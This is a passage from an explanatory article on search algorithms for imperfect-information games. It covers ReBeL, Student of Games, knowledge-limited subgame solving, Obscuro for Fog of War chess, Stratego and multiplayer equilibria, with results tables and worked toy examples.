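where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. Read literally, the formula promises an exact equilibrium whenever the network is perfect, even if the solver runs for only one iteration. That cannot be right, so the second term is better read as C₂/√T, as in DeepStack's theorem.

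The method can draw an early iteration, when the strategies are still poor. ReBeL reduces this risk with a variant of CFR that gives early iterations little weight. Schmid and colleagues point out that the guarantee also requires the same search algorithm in play as in training. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, often search far longer in a match than they did in training.

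### ReBeL's results

In HUNL, ReBeL needed at most five seconds for a decision. The margins in the table are one standard deviation.

| Opponent | ReBeL's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | +9 ± 4 |
| Slumbot | +45 ± 5 |
| Dong Kim, over 7,500 games | +165 ± 69 |
| Local best response | +881 ± 94 |

Kim had done best of the four specialists who played Libratus, losing to it by 29 mbb/g. ReBeL beat Kim by a statistically significant margin, but this is a result against one person. Supremus, which kept DeepStack's clusters and its training on randomly generated situations, beat Slumbot by about four times as much as ReBeL did, so ReBeL's self-play made the method more general but not necessarily stronger at poker.

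Brown and colleagues tested the method outside poker on Liar's Dice. Players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one of them challenges the other. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability. The table compares ReBeL, which looked two actions ahead, with CFR on the whole game. Both used 1,024 iterations.

| Dice per player | CFR on the whole game | ReBeL |
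|---|---|---|
| One with five faces | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| One with six faces | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Two with three faces | 0.002 | 0.017 |

ReBeL's figures are upper bounds. It is about ten times as exploitable as ordinary CFR, which soon becomes impractical as the game grows.

### Student of Games

Schmid, Moravčík and several other developers of DeepStack designed Student of Games to play games with and without hidden information. It keeps the gadget, but replaces DeepStack's fixed lookahead tree with one that grows during the solve. The algorithm, growing-tree CFR, starts with the current public state and the states one action later, then alternates between two phases:

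- **Update:** it runs CFR on the current tree, with a network supplying the values at the edge.
- **Expand:** it simulates a line of play until it leaves the tree, and adds the new public state. Half of the time it chooses actions by the current CFR strategy, and half of the time by a rule from AlphaZero that favours promising and rarely tried moves.

In chess and Go, each expansion adds only one action, because a single good move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds every action, because a good strategy may have to mix several.

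Schmid and colleagues also had to change how a solve gets its limits. In poker, DeepStack can always take them from the previous solve. In other games, the previous tree may not contain the current public state. When it doesn't, Student of Games goes back to the closest earlier state in that tree, uses the limits stored there and adds a single branch to the current state. It grows the tree only beyond the current state.

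The same program played chess, Go, HUNL and Scotland Yard, with a separately trained network for each game. The table shows Elo ratings from tournaments, with the weakest program in each game rated zero. A lead of 400 points means expected scores in a ratio of ten to one. Simulation counts are per move.

| Chess program | Rating | Go program | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 592 | AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 |
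| Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 2,875 |
| Student of Games, 60,000 simulations | 420 | Student of Games, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 |
| Stockfish 8, 4 threads, 1 second | 382 | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 |
| Stockfish 8, 1 thread, 0.1 seconds | 0 | GNU Go | 0 |

Based on their ratings, Student of Games would score about 27% against AlphaZero in chess. In Go, it won only two of 400 games against an AlphaZero that used half as many simulations. Both programs had similar computing resources for training. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's tree search in games without hidden information.

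In HUNL, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million games, a much smaller margin than ReBeL's or Supremus's. The paper describes the ± 3 both as a 95% confidence interval and as one standard error, but Student of Games probably won either way. Local best response, which could only fold or call, lost to it by 434 mbb/g.

Scotland Yard differs more from poker. One player, Mr X, flees across a map of London while the other player's detectives try to catch him within 24 rounds. The detectives see which kind of transport he uses but his position only in certain rounds. The hidden information therefore depends on the players' moves as well as on chance, and a good player has to plan many moves ahead. Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, using 400 simulations per move against PimBot's 10 million.

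### Too many hidden positions

ReBeL and Student of Games must consider every hand a player could hold given the public information. In many games this is impossible. Fog of War chess, or dark chess, differs from chess mainly in that players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and a player wins by capturing the king.

| | HUNL before the flop | Fog of War chess |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that one player cannot tell apart | 1,225 | Often a million, sometimes a billion |
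| Positions that common knowledge does not rule out | 1.6 million | Up to 10¹⁸ or more |

A safe solver has to cover the second row, which includes every position that either player considers possible, every position that a player in one of those would consider possible, and so on. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) shows two very different chess positions connected by nine such steps.

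Kubíček and colleagues use Battleships to show why searching only the positions that the program considers possible fails, though it would be much easier. The player to move knows where their own last ship is, so the ship is in the same place in every position searched. The solver then treats the ship's location as known to the opponent, who would need only two turns to sink it. The player needs three, so every move appears to lose and the solver may as well choose at random. In the real game, the opponent also has to guess, and the player has a good chance of winning.

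A full search is not practical. Even a small version of Battleships, on a board of 25 squares, has more than 100 million combinations of ship positions after the first move. Looking one move ahead produces more than 10 billion lines of play.

### Knowledge-limited subgame solving

Zhang and Sandholm proposed a compromise in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021). In the simplest version, the program re-solves its strategy only for the positions it considers possible. In all other positions, it assumes it keeps playing its blueprint, and it calculates what the opponent could earn. The opponent in the solve still cannot tell these other positions from the real one, so the program can bluff.

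This method is not safe. Suppose only Player One sees a random number from 1 to 100. Both players then choose heads or tails, and Player Two wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. Player One's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, which loses at most 0.04 points per game.

If the number is 17, the program re-solves its strategy for 17 and assumes that it plays the blueprint for the other 99 numbers. Always choosing tails with 17 lowers the overall frequency of heads from 52% to 51.5%, which is an improvement. But the same calculation applies to every number, so the program always chooses tails, and Player Two can then win every game. As in Coordinated Matching Pennies, answers that are reasonable individually combine into a bad strategy. A solver that covered all 100 numbers at once would not have this problem.

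Zhang and Sandholm proved that the program can restore some safety in any of three ways:

- **Learn between games.** The program adds each solution to its blueprint permanently but doesn't use it until the next game. Its exploitability then never rises.
- **Re-solve less often.** The program re-solves only in situations that cannot affect one another in this way, and plays the blueprint elsewhere.
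- **Start from an equilibrium.** If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit the result. An opponent who wants to exploit it must play a strategy that may itself be exploitable.

They also tested the method without any of these precautions, using blueprints with deliberate, systematic flaws. The method lowered exploitability in all nine versions of practical games, which included Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. In Liar's Dice, exploitability fell from 0.181 to 0.125, on a scale from −1 to 1. It rose only in a toy game called 100-matching pennies, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. In that game, chance picks a number, each player can narrow it down to at most two neighbouring numbers, and the payoff for matching choices depends on the number picked.

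### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program for Fog of War chess used this method and lost 9–1 to the highest-rated human. Their later program, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked player. It keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually up to a million, and on each move it does the following:

1. It samples at most a few hundred positions from the list and combines them with the tree from its previous move. It drops any position that, as the program knows, the opponent knows the program has ruled out.
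2. It solves the resulting gadget game with a variant of CFR while adding new positions to the tree, in a similar way to Student of Games.
3. When time runs out, it chooses at random among at most three of the best moves.

Unlike the 2021 program, Obscuro also re-solves its own strategy in positions that it has ruled out but that the opponent may still consider possible. It scored 58% against a version of itself without this feature.

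| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 85% |
| Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 80% (16 wins, 4 losses) |

Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware. The top-ranked player had a night to study the first ten games before the second half of the match.

These results come from play and are not backed by a proof. Obscuro has no value function over public belief states. It takes the value of each position at the edge of its tree from Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that assumes both players see the whole board. In the rock-paper-scissors variant where scissors counts double, fixed values of this kind gave a solver no basis for choosing a strategy. Zhang and Sandholm expected the problem to matter less in Fog of War chess, where a position's value depends mostly on how many pieces each side has left.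 Obscuro still scored 55% against the 2021 program when they replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple formula, which means that much of the improvement came from the search.

Stratego now has a better claim than Fog of War chess, which Zhang and Sandholm name, to be the turn-based game with the most hidden information in which a program has surpassed humans. Each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, which can start in about 10³³ arrangements. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues report reaching a level far above human play for a few thousand dollars. Their program, Ataraxos, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it uses a second neural network to guess the hidden pieces and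 searches only plausible arrangements.

Some researchers leave out search altogether. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network that learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information by playing itself for seven days on four graphics cards. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### More than two players

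With a third player, equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee and are no longer interchangeable. When two players have exactly opposed interests, each can play a strategy from any equilibrium, regardless of which equilibrium the other's strategy comes from.

Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays one chip to each of them. "Everyone chooses heads" is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses two chips. "Everyone chooses tails" is another. If Player One follows the first equilibrium and the others follow the second, Player One loses two chips in every game. If Player One chooses at random and the others always choose the same side, Player One still loses one chip per game on average. No strategy guarantees Player One a smaller average loss, although the rules are the same for all three players.

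In a game with three players, equilibrium values need not be unique. Suppose Player Three decides whether Player One pays Player Two a chip or the reverse, and gains nothing in either case. Both decisions are equilibria, and the game is worth −1 to Player One in the first and +1 in the second. A value network for public belief states would therefore have no single correct value to learn.

The argument for re-solving depends on there being only two players, so that limiting the opponent's gains also limits the program's losses. With three players, a new strategy can keep one opponent within the limits while the other gains at the program's expense. Schmid adds that equilibria are harder to compute in games with more players, and that it is unclear which strategies would be desirable in them.

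Re-solving can still work well in practice. Pluribus, the poker program for more than two players, beat professionals without any guarantee of this kind, but it depended on the structure of poker. Zhang and Sandholm explain that poker solvers can organise the calculation so that it grows with the number of hands one player may hold, not with the number of combinations of hands across the table. They say Pluribus would not have been feasible without this shortcut. Work on a safe method for more than two players continues, most recently in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026).
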